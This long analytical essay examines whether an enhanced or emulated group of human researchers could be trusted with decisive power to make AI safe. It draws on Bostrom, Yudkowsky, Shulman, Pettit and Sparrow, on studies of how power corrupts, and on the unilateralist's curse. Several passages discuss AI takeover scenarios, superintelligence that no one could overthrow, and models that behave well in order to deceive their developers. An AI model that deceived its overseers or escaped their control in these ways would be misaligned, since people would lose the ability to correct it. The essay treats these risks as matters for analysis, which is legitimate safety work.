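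Critch and Yudkowsky both assume that a safe AI could not protect people well enough while other projects carried on. One commenter questioned this, suggesting that the leading project could supply vaccines and other defences, help rivals to cooperate, and threaten to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people. The commenter later withdrew the comment after noticing that a cautious project might fall behind less careful ones. If the plan worked, the group would interfere with fewer people, but it would still need the power to carry out its threat.

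### What an international halt would change

*AGI Ruin* says that powerful actors who refrain from building AGI only delay the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely worldwide. MIRI now wants a similar halt before anyone enhances researchers. This relies on the kind of broad coordination that Critch favoured and Wentworth thought unlikely.

If governments managed to agree on a halt, they would have inspectors and a way to punish violations before the group produced any results. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) separates the techniques that make AI safe from the ability to evaluate risk and from the restraint needed to avoid building dangerous systems. It treats a global pause and enhanced human labour as separate milestones. Under this division, an enhanced group could develop the techniques and help with the evaluation, while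 governments provided the restraint. The group's purpose would then not require decisive power, and the fourth premise would be false.

Governments could license developers to build advanced AI only if they use a costly method, and could share a dangerous method only with licensed developers. But the governments might then fight over the method. A country that had it could leave the agreement and race ahead, confident that its AI would obey. The group could reduce this temptation by giving the method to all members at once, though the most technically advanced country could still use it first.

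The group would face the dilemma again if the halt began to fail. Suppose governments limit AI training to a thousandth of the computing power that a dangerous system needs, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. The limit would stop working after about ten years unless governments kept lowering it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the enhanced researchers may need decades. If the group's method were still unfinished then, it would have a strong motive to enforce safety itself, so it may cooperate with governments only while the halt holds.

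### Advice that nobody else can check

Even while the halt held, governments would depend on the group to tell them when to end it, and they couldn't check the group's work. Airline passengers can't judge a pilot's decisions either, but they know that millions of flights have landed safely. An enhanced group would have no such record on the question that mattered most. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first try with a system capable of killing everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

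The group could build a track record of correct predictions on easier questions, such as how weaker AI systems will behave in experiments. But Yudkowsky also warns that some problems may appear only in more capable systems, including the tendency to behave well to deceive the developers. Correct predictions about weaker systems would show that the group was competent, but not that its final method would work. They would also be weak evidence that the group was honest.

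A mathematical proof would help more, since officials could check it by computer without having to trust its author. They would still have to decide whether the theorem matched what they meant by safety, and perhaps only enhanced people could judge that. Arbital discusses an AI that can only prove theorems people chose in advance. There is no obvious way to save the world with such an AI, because nobody yet knows which theorems would be enough. The enhanced group could choose the theorems itself, but governments would then have to trust its choice.

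A group whose advice governments cannot check has power if they would follow that advice whatever it was. It would have more power when it advised against ending the halt. A government that believed a mistake could kill everyone would hesitate to overrule a warning, so the group could prolong the halt, and remain important, for years. If the group said AI was safe, governments could keep the halt in place while they looked for other opinions. They would be less free to wait if the halt was failing, because waiting would then be dangerous too.

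The group could also include its own values in its technical advice. It might say that an AI is safe only if it gives equal weight to everyone's interests, or only if it refuses certain orders from governments. Officials could not tell whether this was an engineering requirement or the group's politics. The researchers might not be sure either, since even an honest group can mistake its preferences for engineering requirements.

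This influence is not in itself a decisive strategic advantage, because the governments keep their armies and can stop listening to the group. The situation changes if the governments build a superintelligent AI to a design that only the group understands. Even if they owned the data centre and gave the order to switch the system on, they would have no way of knowing whether it would obey them or the group.

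## Whether good intentions would last

Governments that switched on an AI whose design only the group understood would be relying on the group's good intentions. Everyone else would be too, if the group held power that nobody could resist. The fifth premise is that good intentions do not reliably limit such power. Advocates have a serious answer, that the group would consist of people and a project could choose good ones.

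### Starting from a decent mind

In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists four ways to give a superintelligent system acceptable motives. Programmers could write the motives in directly, confine the system's ambitions to a narrow task, or give it a procedure for working out what people would want. They could also start with a mind that already has acceptable motives and make it smarter, which Bostrom calls augmentation. *Superintelligence 14*, the post on this part of the book in Grace's reading group, gives brain emulations as an example, which would probably have human desires, at least at first.

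Enhancing or emulating people is attractive because nobody has to write human values down. A decent person already cares about the right things. The same post mentions the view that value is fragile, so a specification with one small mistake might be as useless as a phone number with one wrong digit. Bostrom says augmentation looks better the more one despairs of the alternatives, which may be why it appeals to Yudkowsky and Soares.

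In the 2008 debate that he and Hanson later reprinted, Yudkowsky said that a mind more powerful than any other could still be benevolent if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. In his view, whether it would be benevolent depends on what it ultimately wants.

Starting with a human mind might also make failure less complete. If enhancement slightly damaged someone's values, the result could be much worse than the best possible future but still much better than extinction. But people are capable of malice, so a corrupted human mind might cause something worse than extinction, which an indifferent machine would have less reason to do.

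Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, points out that augmentation may magnify the original person's flaws. He would welcome a superintelligent Florence Nightingale but not a superintelligent Hitler. Few candidates would be so easy to judge, and a project would have to choose among people who had never had much opportunity to act on their worst faults.

### Who would come forward

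The first people to volunteer for brain scanning would be unusually tolerant of risk, because the scan would destroy the brain and might not produce a working emulation. Shulman expects that when emulations experiment on their own brains, most alterations will leave a mind impaired or mentally ill. The experimenters would have to delete the failures and carry on. Anyone who found this horrifying would drop out, and the group would lose some of its most cautious members.

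Scanning the brains of people cryopreserved after death would avoid the need for living volunteers willing to risk their lives, but it would restrict the choice to people who had arranged to have their brains frozen. Many people who worry about AI like the idea of uploading, so the pool might include some careful people, but that does not mean most people who like the idea worry about AI.

Ambition would also affect who is chosen. In a discussion with Hanson about what lets one competitor pull far ahead, Yudkowsky noted that competitors who don't want a superior position probably won't get one. Someone has to found the project, raise the money and argue for a place among the first people scanned, and people who want influence are more likely to do these things. A safety group would want people of good character, but it would also need rare technical talent, and it might not find twenty people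 with both.

A hypothetical example shows how much self-selection could matter. Suppose that 5% of candidates secretly want power for themselves, and a screening process rejects 80% of them along with 10% of the honest candidates. About 1.2% of those who pass are then power-seekers, and a group of twenty has about a 21% chance of including at least one. If power-seekers are more eager to apply and make up 20% of candidates, about 5% of those who pass are power-seekers, and the chance rises to about 66%. If the project then made 50 copies of each member, admitting one power-seeker would put 50 in the group.

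The 80% figure may be too high, because clever candidates can work out what the examiners want to hear. A long record of generosity is harder to fake than interview answers, but it only shows how someone behaved when other people could hold them to account. Some candidates may answer honestly and pass without knowing how they would behave with more power.

Outsiders would know even less than the examiners. Hanson said he could imagine a Stalin running an emulation project based on strict loyalty. Shulman replied that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run one the same way, for fear of what would happen if someone else succeeded first. A foreign government that saw secrecy, loyalty tests and a rush for hardware could not tell from these signs which kind of group was running the project.

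### How enhancement could change a person

Even well-chosen people might not keep their good intentions after being enhanced or emulated. Bostrom describes human motivation as complex, evolved and poorly understood, and he doubts that it would survive a huge increase in intelligence unharmed. An imperfect emulation might reproduce a person's intellect without all of their personality. He thinks biological enhancement could also subtly affect motives, though perhaps to a lesser degree. The project's funders would struggle to get any guarantee about how its members would turn out.

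He adds that an AI with a simple, mathematically specified design might be easier to check, even though it would be much less like us. This is a fair point about an ideal design, but the neural networks companies now build are also very hard to inspect.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 14* pointed out that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically, and that small errors in a simulation might build up and have a similar effect. Injuries show that character depends on the physical brain, but they are weaker evidence about how enhancement would affect character, because an injury is uncontrolled damage, whereas engineers would try to avoid unintended changes.

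The engineers might not notice when they failed. Hanson imagined a project trying many shortcuts to make its emulations cheaper, checking after each one that the emulation was still sane. A sanity test would detect confusion and delusions, but a person can become colder or more arrogant while remaining sane. A short test would also miss the slow madness that Yudkowsky feared in people who "seemed nice at first".

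Attempts to make emulations more intelligent would be riskier than attempts to make them cheaper. Since nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, a project might imitate evolution. It would make many copies of a mind, change them at random, give them difficult problems, keep the best performers and repeat the process. The problems would test only ability, so if a change made someone better at mathematics but less compassionate, the project would count it as a success and start the next round from that person.

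This is a form of value drift, a change in someone's aims that their earlier self would not have endorsed. It could happen without any single alarming step. For example, if each of twenty rounds had a 2% chance of doing moral damage that the tests missed, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 33%.

The group could reduce the risk by waiting long enough between rounds for the improved minds to look for damage and design better tests. It could also stop once its members were modestly smarter than the best humans, and have them work on AI alignment instead of on their own brains. Both measures require patience, and Shulman warned that competition could force emulations to adopt changes that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. A halt would reduce that pressure on the group, so the advocates' insistence on one also makes their claims about motives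 more plausible.

A person's values could also change through reasoning alone. Danaher imagines a superintelligent human who becomes an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into existence, and concludes that human annihilation would be best. Such a person might be gentle, honest and healthy. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that smarter researchers would be better at rejecting attractive mistakes, perhaps including this one. But enhancement might improve people's ability to build arguments more than their willingness to doubt them. The psychologist Keith Stanovich treats intelligence and rationality as separate qualities, and a project that selected people for intelligence might not get rational ones.

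Isolation would add to the strain on emulations. At 100 times normal speed, a one-hour meeting with an official would last more than four days for an emulation, most of it spent waiting for the next word. They would come to prefer each other's company. After some decades, they might regard the ordinary people they set out to protect as slow and slightly unreal. Bostrom mentions a similar danger in enhanced organizations, whose attitude to outsiders could get worse as they became more capable.

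A community of a few dozen emulations would not necessarily go mad, since humans lived in small bands for most of their history. Unlike the emulations, though, foragers met their neighbours face to face and lived at the same speed as everyone else. The emulations could slow down to talk to friends and family outside, but would lose some of their lead. The first emulation might have no companions if the project could run only one, and its makers would have to decide whether to start it alone or wait.

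### Saved copies and moral learning

The best reply to these worries is that if a changed emulation turns cruel, the project can restore a saved version, as a superorganism would do routinely. In his exchange with Hanson, Shulman added that earlier versions of a mind could test how learning and modification had affected later ones. These earlier versions would share the original values and know the person very well.

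Restoring a saved mind would also erase any abilities it had gained since it was saved. If Hanson is right that values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind, the project could not keep the new intelligence while restoring the old values. It would have to choose between keeping a brilliant mind it no longer trusted and restoring an earlier version that was too limited for the work. It would be tempted to decide that the change in values was acceptable. Biologically enhanced people could not return to an earlier state at all.

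Resets would also prevent good changes. Suppose a project had scanned a kind and thoughtful slave owner in 1780 and restored him from that scan every month. He might never have had time to change his mind about slavery. If one copy had become an abolitionist, an earlier version asked to judge it might have reported that its values had drifted. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will find as shocking as we find slavery, and nobody knows which ones. A group with decisive power that never changed its mind could impose those views on everyone for a very long time.

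As a compromise, the project could let one copy think and live freely for some years, then have it try to persuade its saved earlier self that its new views were better. The project would keep only the changes the earlier self accepted. But a much smarter copy might persuade its earlier self of almost anything, so agreement would be weak evidence of moral progress. The project could narrow the gap between versions, but that would slow the learning and would not prevent a long series of small persuasions.

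### What power might do to them

Power itself can also change people. In two essays from 2008, *Why Does Power Corrupt?* and *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky suggests an evolutionary reason. Suppose some of our ancestors overthrew a bad chief, sincerely promising to do better, and then exploited the position as the old chief had. They would have won supporters by being sincere and then left more descendants by being selfish. Natural selection could therefore have produced people who honestly expect to rule well but change once they are in charge.

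If this is right, a safety researcher's sincere belief that she would use power well is weak evidence that she would. Yudkowsky concludes that, for the good of the tribe, people should refuse to seize power even when seizing it seems to benefit the tribe. The argument fits poorly with his later description of humans as "pre-aligned", because a faithful emulation would inherit this tendency along with human kindness, whereas an AI with a different origin might have neither. However, the argument is only a plausible story about prehistory, and it doesn't show how strong the tendency is or how many people lack it. George Washington, for example, gave up command of an army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797.

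Shulman thought even a well-meaning group could end up behaving like a selfish elite. In the debate with Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagined the top ten thousand party members in North Korea choosing whether to share the resources of the future with everyone or keep them. He would not have been surprised if they kept them for a millionfold gain. He thought a group "with initially noble intentions" that had consolidated global power could plausibly drift to the same position over time. He also noted that many ruling elites, though nasty, are not nearly that bad.

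Rulers usually have selfish reasons to treat their subjects tolerably, because they can tax and trade with them. Shulman pointed out that these reasons disappear when machines or emulations do the work so cheaply that human labour is worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. Only altruistic reasons would remain. He expected most groups in this position to begin by disarming everyone else and killing only where necessary to stop rivals, so the early stages might look fairly restrained.

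Psychologists have studied smaller kinds of power in experiments. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders who decided how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could benefit the group, or take more for themselves and reduce the total. In a first study of 478 people, giving leaders more followers and giving them more freedom to choose each led to more selfish choices. A second study followed 240 people over repeated decisions. Participants who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

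DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, got a more encouraging result. They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students, measuring each person's moral identity, which is how important traits such as caring and fairness are to their sense of self. In the experiment, some students wrote about a time when they had power and others about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, and taking more improved their chance of winning $100. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Of those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

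The first result suggests that the effect of selecting for honesty wears off. The second suggests that power makes people behave more as they already were, which would favour careful selection. I expect the first to be the better guide because the leaders in that study controlled other people's money, whereas the students in the second only remembered having power. Remembered or imagined power may have little effect on behaviour. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on "power poses" with 200 people instead of 42. The participants reported feeling more powerful but, unlike the original participants, did not take more risks.

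These results are weak evidence about how an enhanced group would behave. The participants risked small sums for about an hour, with no cause to serve, no longtime colleagues, and no chance to rewrite the rules. A researcher who thinks she is saving the world may find it easier to resist money, but she would also have a much better excuse for keeping power than a student has for taking an extra point.

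### Honest mistakes

Even if every member stays kind and unselfish, the group could still do something terrible because one of them makes a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this becomes more likely as more people gain the ability to act alone. They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and have to decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it becomes widely known.

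In their model, several people each estimate the value of an action, and each acts if the estimate is positive. Their errors are independent and no more likely to be too high than too low. But the action happens if even one person approves, so the most optimistic estimate decides. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be beneficial, the chance that somebody does it is

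1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 65%. Better judgement that cut each person's chance of error to 1% would lower this to just under 10%. But with 1,000 independent minds, even a 1% chance of error each would make it almost certain that someone would act.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had good motives when he set off the British bomb project. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. An enhanced researcher who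 released a method for controlling AI because she feared a rival would face a similar choice.

The unilateralist's curse applies only to things one person can do. Conquering a country takes many people, but a single member of the group could publish a dangerous method, leak a brain scan or, with the right passwords, start an AI. One person can also wrongly block a good plan if it needs everyone's consent. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, requiring unanimity would block it about 65% of the time.

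In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks existing institutions already contain the curse in many areas. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little harm, because later trials will probably reveal the side effects. He thinks the curse matters most where the danger is a rare disaster, where regulation is weak, or where the technology is new. Enhanced researchers working on superintelligent AI would probably face all three conditions.

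Members could protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, the values of possible actions and the errors in judging them are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule for a group of two is for each person to act only if their own estimate of an action's value exceeds 0.54, and for a group of four the threshold rises to 1. In effect, each person asks what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same action and decided against it.

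This is a lot to ask of someone who believes that delay could kill everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, offers simpler norms that let people disagree but not act on their disagreement. For instance, the group could let its tallest member decide. Even this arbitrary rule would cut the 65% risk to 10%, because only one person's error would matter.

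### Votes among copies

A majority vote works much better than letting the tallest member decide, if the voters make independent mistakes. If six of the ten have to approve, the chance that they wrongly approve a harmful act falls to about 0.015%, or one in 6,800. If each member has a 90% chance of recognising a good act, a majority will approve it more than 99.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues relate this to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a large group's combined judgement tends to be right if each member is right more often than not and their errors are uncorrelated.

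Copies of one person would not meet the last condition, because they start with the same gaps in knowledge. The table uses invented cases to show what happens when some of the 10% chance of error is shared. In the middle case, there is a 5% chance that everyone makes the same mistake, and individual errors bring each person's total chance of error to 10%.

| Ten members | Harmful act happens if any one can act alone | Harmful act happens if six must agree |
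|---|---|---|
| Independent people | 65% | 0.015% |
| Half of each person's error shared | 45% | 5% |
| Identical copies that always agree | 10% | 10% |

Using identical copies of one researcher reduces the danger of a lone fanatic, since one copy is unlikely to approve of something the others reject. But it makes voting almost useless. Ten identical copies are no better protected from error than one copy deciding alone, because they are likely to make the same mistakes, yet their unanimous vote might look very reassuring to an observer.

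The project could give each original person one vote, however many copies there are. With 20 people and 50 copies of each, it would count 20 opinions instead of 1,000. It could also give copies different information before asking them to judge. Bostrom similarly suggests building several question-answering AI systems with slightly different code and knowledge, keeping them from communicating, and trusting an answer more if they all give it. Copies of the same person would still share a childhood and temperament, though.

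Twenty different people might not be very independent either. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* pointed out that if 90% of a population get their opinion from the same guru, their agreement is little better evidence than the guru's opinion alone. If a project recruited only people who shared its view of the danger, its members would probably make the same mistake about when the danger justified drastic action.

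The post argues that acting alone has often done good, citing Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman among others. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history. Many important advances came from people whom existing institutions tried to suppress. One commenter replied that such cases often violate the model's assumption that everybody is pursuing the common good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, against the wishes of officials who had their own reasons for hiding it.

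An enhanced group would need different rules for different acts. Requiring a majority before anyone starts an AI makes sense if the members are honest but fallible. If most of them have begun to drift from their original intentions, the group needs someone who will ignore the vote and warn people outside. The group could let any member speak out while requiring a majority for dangerous acts, but a member who explained exactly what was wrong with the group's AI might have to reveal how to build it.

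## Whether well-used power would still be objectionable

Outsiders could find the group hard to correct even with help from inside, because a member who wanted to warn people about its AI might have to publish a dangerous secret. Suppose outsiders never need to correct the group, because its members keep their good intentions, power does not corrupt them, and they make no terrible mistakes. It may seem that nobody would then have anything to complain about.

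The claim that good intentions limit a group's power is true if it means that kind people do less harm with their power than cruel people would, but usually false if it means that kind people have less power. If a locksmith keeps a key to every house in town and has never used one, her honesty explains why nobody has lost anything, but she can still open every door. Similarly, Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage depends on what the holder could do, not on what the holder wants.

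A group's intentions can affect how much power it acquires. Modest researchers might ask for fewer computers or refuse the passwords to a data centre. But they cannot give up their cognitive lead without giving up their work, and people tend to give more power to those with a good reputation.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the best-known modern account of why unused power matters. He belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that a free person has no master. Its standard example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him and lets him work, marry and travel as he likes. According to the theory of negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want, so this slave is free in most of what he does. Republicans disagree, because he needs his master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

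Pettit calls this condition domination. One person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. A king's tax cut is therefore arbitrary even if everyone enjoys it, while an unpopular tax is not arbitrary if citizens can debate, challenge and repeal it.

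*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses this account against the hope that a superintelligent AI might be safe because it was friendly. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that it would not be enough for an AI to ask people what they wanted before it acted, because a free people's government must justify itself to them and must lose its power if it fails to convince them. Their final check is that they can overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

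Sparrow does not think a promise of permanent kindness solves the problem. People would still depend on the AI's wishes if it could harm them whenever it wanted to. The AI would have to be incapable of acting against people, and he doubts that engineers could guarantee this.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People who depend on someone's goodwill learn to guess what that person wants and avoid annoying them, and they find it harder to make plans. Sparrow notes that many women and employees know this from experience. Even someone who thinks the kindly master's slave is free should count these as real burdens, which people bear even if the master does nothing.

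### Rulers who were once our equals

Sparrow's argument applies easily to human rulers, since republicans first developed their ideas to criticise kings and slave owners. It is in one respect stronger against humans, because his most difficult case is a machine whose design makes it unable to want to harm anyone, and nobody could say that about a person.

Enhanced researchers would start out as citizens, with employers, relatives and a duty to obey the law, so other people would already have ways to hold them to account, which nobody has with a newly built superintelligence. These would help only while someone could still enforce them. Once the group was too strong for the courts, ordinary citizens would have no control over its members, even if those members remembered being ordinary citizens themselves.

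In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects to Sparrow's reasoning by applying it to God. Many philosophers describe God as all-powerful and perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could remove him. If we should never want anyone to dominate us, we should hope that God does not exist, which many people, including some atheists, would find hard to accept.

Luck then imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack alien civilisations to protect its luxuries. An AI that could never act against human interests would let the massacre happen, whereas one that dominated humanity could prevent it. Luck prefers the second AI and concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us for the right reasons. He compares this power to stop us with the power of parents, since children would lose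 the care they need if their parents could not overrule them.

Luck is right that freedom from domination is not all that matters. But his defence works only for a ruler who reliably interferes for the right reasons. God does so by definition, but there is no such guarantee for twenty researchers, and Luck is not confident that even a friendly superintelligence would. Parents' power normally ends when their children grow up, and a court can end it sooner. Atrocities can sometimes be prevented without a ruler whom nobody can remove. Police stop violent people every day, and citizens can take the police to court.

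### Whether ordinary people would count as incompetent

The group might reply that societies already deny some people an equal say. The philosopher Daniel Wikler considers this reply in "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement" and asks whether people with enhanced minds could rightly take away everyone else's rights for humanitarian reasons. Hanson (2009) quotes his answer in *Future Incompetence*: "In a word: yes."

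Wikler argues that competence depends on a person's surroundings. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on certain farms but need supervision in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Society then takes away some of that person's rights to protect them, though a humane society takes as few as it can. If an enhanced majority rearranged the world to suit itself, people of ordinary ability might need supervision too. Wikler asks whether we would object only because we would be the ones under guardianship. Hanson calls this a great test for anyone who thinks a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives.

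Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes a similar possibility in politics. Adults do not let children vote, and they run institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. People with far greater abilities might claim the same right to set up institutions too sophisticated for the rest of us. Douglas treats this as an unusual kind of harm because enhancing some people would make it permissible to exclude others whom it was wrong to exclude before.

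*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends people of ordinary ability on liberal grounds. It accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but rejects Wikler's argument that enhanced people may therefore do the same to everyone else. One way to resist that argument is to treat competence as a threshold, so that people who meet it remain competent however capable others become. For example, a patient who understands an operation and its risks may refuse it, even though the surgeon understands it far better.

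Wikler could reply that the threshold rises as life becomes more complicated. But he has an enhanced majority in mind, whereas a few dozen researchers would need great power before they could rearrange society. They would then be making the world too difficult for other people and using that difficulty to justify ruling them.

His argument is stronger when applied to alignment. If ordinary people cannot tell a real solution from an appealing but wrong one, it may be right to let better-qualified people decide whether an AI is safe, as governments let engineers decide whether a bridge is safe. This would not entitle the experts to decide what the AI should do or who should benefit from it. Even a person under guardianship can have a court dismiss a bad guardian, a protection that people ruled by an unstoppable group would lack.

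### The case for a lesser evil

Someone can accept that the group would dominate everyone and still support it, because domination may be better than extinction. Discussing biological enhancement, Douglas points out that a rule against ever accepting a serious risk is no help when every option carries one. Refusing to let the group take power is therefore not automatically the cautious choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 40% without the group and 5% with it, but that the group brings a 20% chance of permanent domination. Someone minimising expected harm would reject the group only if they thought permanent domination was more than 1.75 times as bad as extinction, and few people would think that.

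Concentrated power might also prevent endless competition. Shulman worries that rival groups of emulations might settle space and spend almost everything they found on spreading faster, leaving little for lives worth living. No authority could easily catch them once they had scattered, so a singleton able to prevent this would have to form first. His case for benevolent early emulations therefore depends on timing. If the first emulations have good values, they can build the singleton before competition changes what emulations want.

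Cheap, destructive weapons are another argument for central power. An engineered disease, for example, may be much easier to release than to stop. Suppose that everyone able to make such a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it each year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of an attack within a year is just under 10%, and with 10,000 it is about 63%. If defences cannot keep up, somebody has to prevent the technology from spreading, and they need more power than the people they are restraining.

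This shows that an authority may have to be very strong, but not that an enhanced group should be that authority. It is also a problem for republicans, because Sparrow's final check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and they may be unable to overthrow an authority that keeps every dangerous weapon from them.

Dividing the authority might help. Shulman describes mixed inspection teams made up of copies from each rival power, in which every member could independently warn the world of a violation. The teams would send only short, public messages, to make it hard to hide coded ones, and would regularly return to a saved state so that members could not pass military secrets to their own side. Such a system could restrain dangerous projects without giving one group the final decision, though the rivals would have to agree to it first.

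### What people would lose under a good ruler

In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers similar arguments about advanced AI. It accepts that a single dominant power could reduce the pressure to neglect safety, the danger of war between great powers and the misuse of biological weapons. But it denies that the only choices are a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe, because regulation, international agreements and technical progress might control the same risks. Like Critch, it warns that the prospect of a single winner could make rivals take bigger risks.

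A third option can change the result of the earlier example. Suppose an international agency carried a 10% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of permanent domination. It would then be better than the enhanced group for anyone who thinks permanent domination is more than about 28% as bad as extinction. The lesser-evil defence therefore depends on whether a workable agency is available. Critch and Wentworth disagreed about this in their argument over pivotal acts.

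80,000 Hours also explains what people might lose under a benevolent dictator. Nearly everyone would have no say in the decisions that shaped their lives. A small group would also carry a narrower range of values and ways of life into the future, and might make its moral blind spots permanent. 80,000 Hours admits that these arguments feel "more brittle" than the common-sense objection to giving a handful of people control of the future. It also admits that rulers who cared about ethics might encourage more moral reflection.

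These losses would be hard to reverse. Once machines or emulations did most of the work, strikes and uprisings would achieve little. An AI government could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator died, and an emulated ruler would not have to die.

The profile mentions rulers who closely resemble the proposed safety group. They might be unusually capable people who reluctantly took power because others were racing to build unsafe AI. With enough wealth for everyone and no fear of losing power, they could let everyone live well and would have less reason to silence critics. The profile treats this as possible but not very persuasive. The scenario also doesn't answer the republican objection, because even a rich and comfortable slave is subject to a master's power.

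### If the alternative is a takeover by AI

People who defend the group as a lesser evil usually mean that it would be less bad than an unaligned AI. Davidson (2025) questions this ranking in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought. He thought the AI models of the time were kinder and more honest than people, because developers try to reward only good behaviour, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. He acknowledges a weakness in this argument, which is that training rewards a model for appearing nice. He also expects later models to spend more of their training on automated tasks that reward productivity, which could make them less kind.

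A fair comparison has to look at the AI systems and people that would seize power, and they are probably worse than average. Even if AI systems had better moral character than humans on average, those that seized power could be worse than the humans who did. For example, suppose moral character follows a bell curve in both groups, with an average score of 0 for humans and 1 for AI systems, but the AI scores are three times as spread out. If only those below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8.

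Even so, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He thinks whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for law, cooperation and other people's freedom, and only partly on their ultimate goals, so an AI that took over might still want much that people value. A human who took over might be narcissistic, vengeful or sadistic, and could make enormous mistakes that a smarter AI would avoid.

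In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and reached the opposite view, that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. The answer depends largely on what an unaligned AI would want. Davidson expects it to have goals that humans would recognise and mostly approve of. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to cause human extinction, in which case almost any human ruler would be better.

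Some of Davidson's worries about human rulers also apply less to a safety group than to an ordinary dictator. A careful project would try to keep out sadists, and enhanced members should make fewer foolish mistakes. But his point about law and freedom applies directly to such a group. It could have excellent goals and still seize power because it gave too little weight to other people's consent, and its subjects would then live under rulers who had already acted without their consent.

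### One act, a veto and a century of rule

The strength of the arguments on both sides depends on how long the group uses its power and for what. Suppose first that it disables every project about to build an unaligned AI, publishes a safe method and disbands, all within a month. The lesser-evil defence is very strong here. The republican objection is weaker than usual, because Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, and this would be brief and limited to one kind of activity. The group would still owe people an answer for what it had done, just as a hiker who justifiably breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard should still tell the owner and pay for the door.

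However, disbanding might not end the group's power. Emulations could delete their saved copies, but outsiders could not be sure they had deleted them all. Biologically enhanced people would still be brilliant and could easily contact one another. Some of the disabled projects might also restart, so someone would have to keep monitoring them.

Suppose the group keeps watch itself, with a permanent veto over advanced AI. It uses the veto three times in fifty years and is right each time. Most people would hardly notice it, but governments would clear their plans with the group and try not to offend it. If AI ran the hospitals, factories and armies by then, a veto over AI would affect almost everything. Many democracies let unelected judges strike down laws, but other people appoint the judges, and legislators can amend the constitution. A technology that never stops being dangerous would be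 a good reason for a permanent office with a veto, but the group's members have no special right to occupy it forever.

The hardest case is a group that governs well for a century, ending war, hunger and most diseases. Someone who cares only about welfare might see nothing wrong, and a hundred good years would be much better evidence of the group's character than any test before it took power. But people would have no way to reject its idea of a good life, and those born under its rule would never have agreed to it. If the alternative was extinction, people could be grateful that the group took over. By the hundredth year, though, the emergency would be long past, hardly anyone would remember voting in an election that mattered, and the group could cite their inexperience as a reason to stay in charge.

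## What could limit the group besides its intentions

A group that had ruled for a century would have had time to remove any limit on its power. An effective limit therefore has to exist before the group gets far ahead, and people outside the group have to enforce it. It also has to keep working even if those people think more slowly or less well than the group's members.

### The time between reviews

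Most oversight follows the calendar. Emulations would live through much more time between reviews than their overseers would.

| Outside check | Time lived at 5 times normal speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily report | 5 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| Weekly review | 5 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| Annual audit | 5 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Election every four years | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

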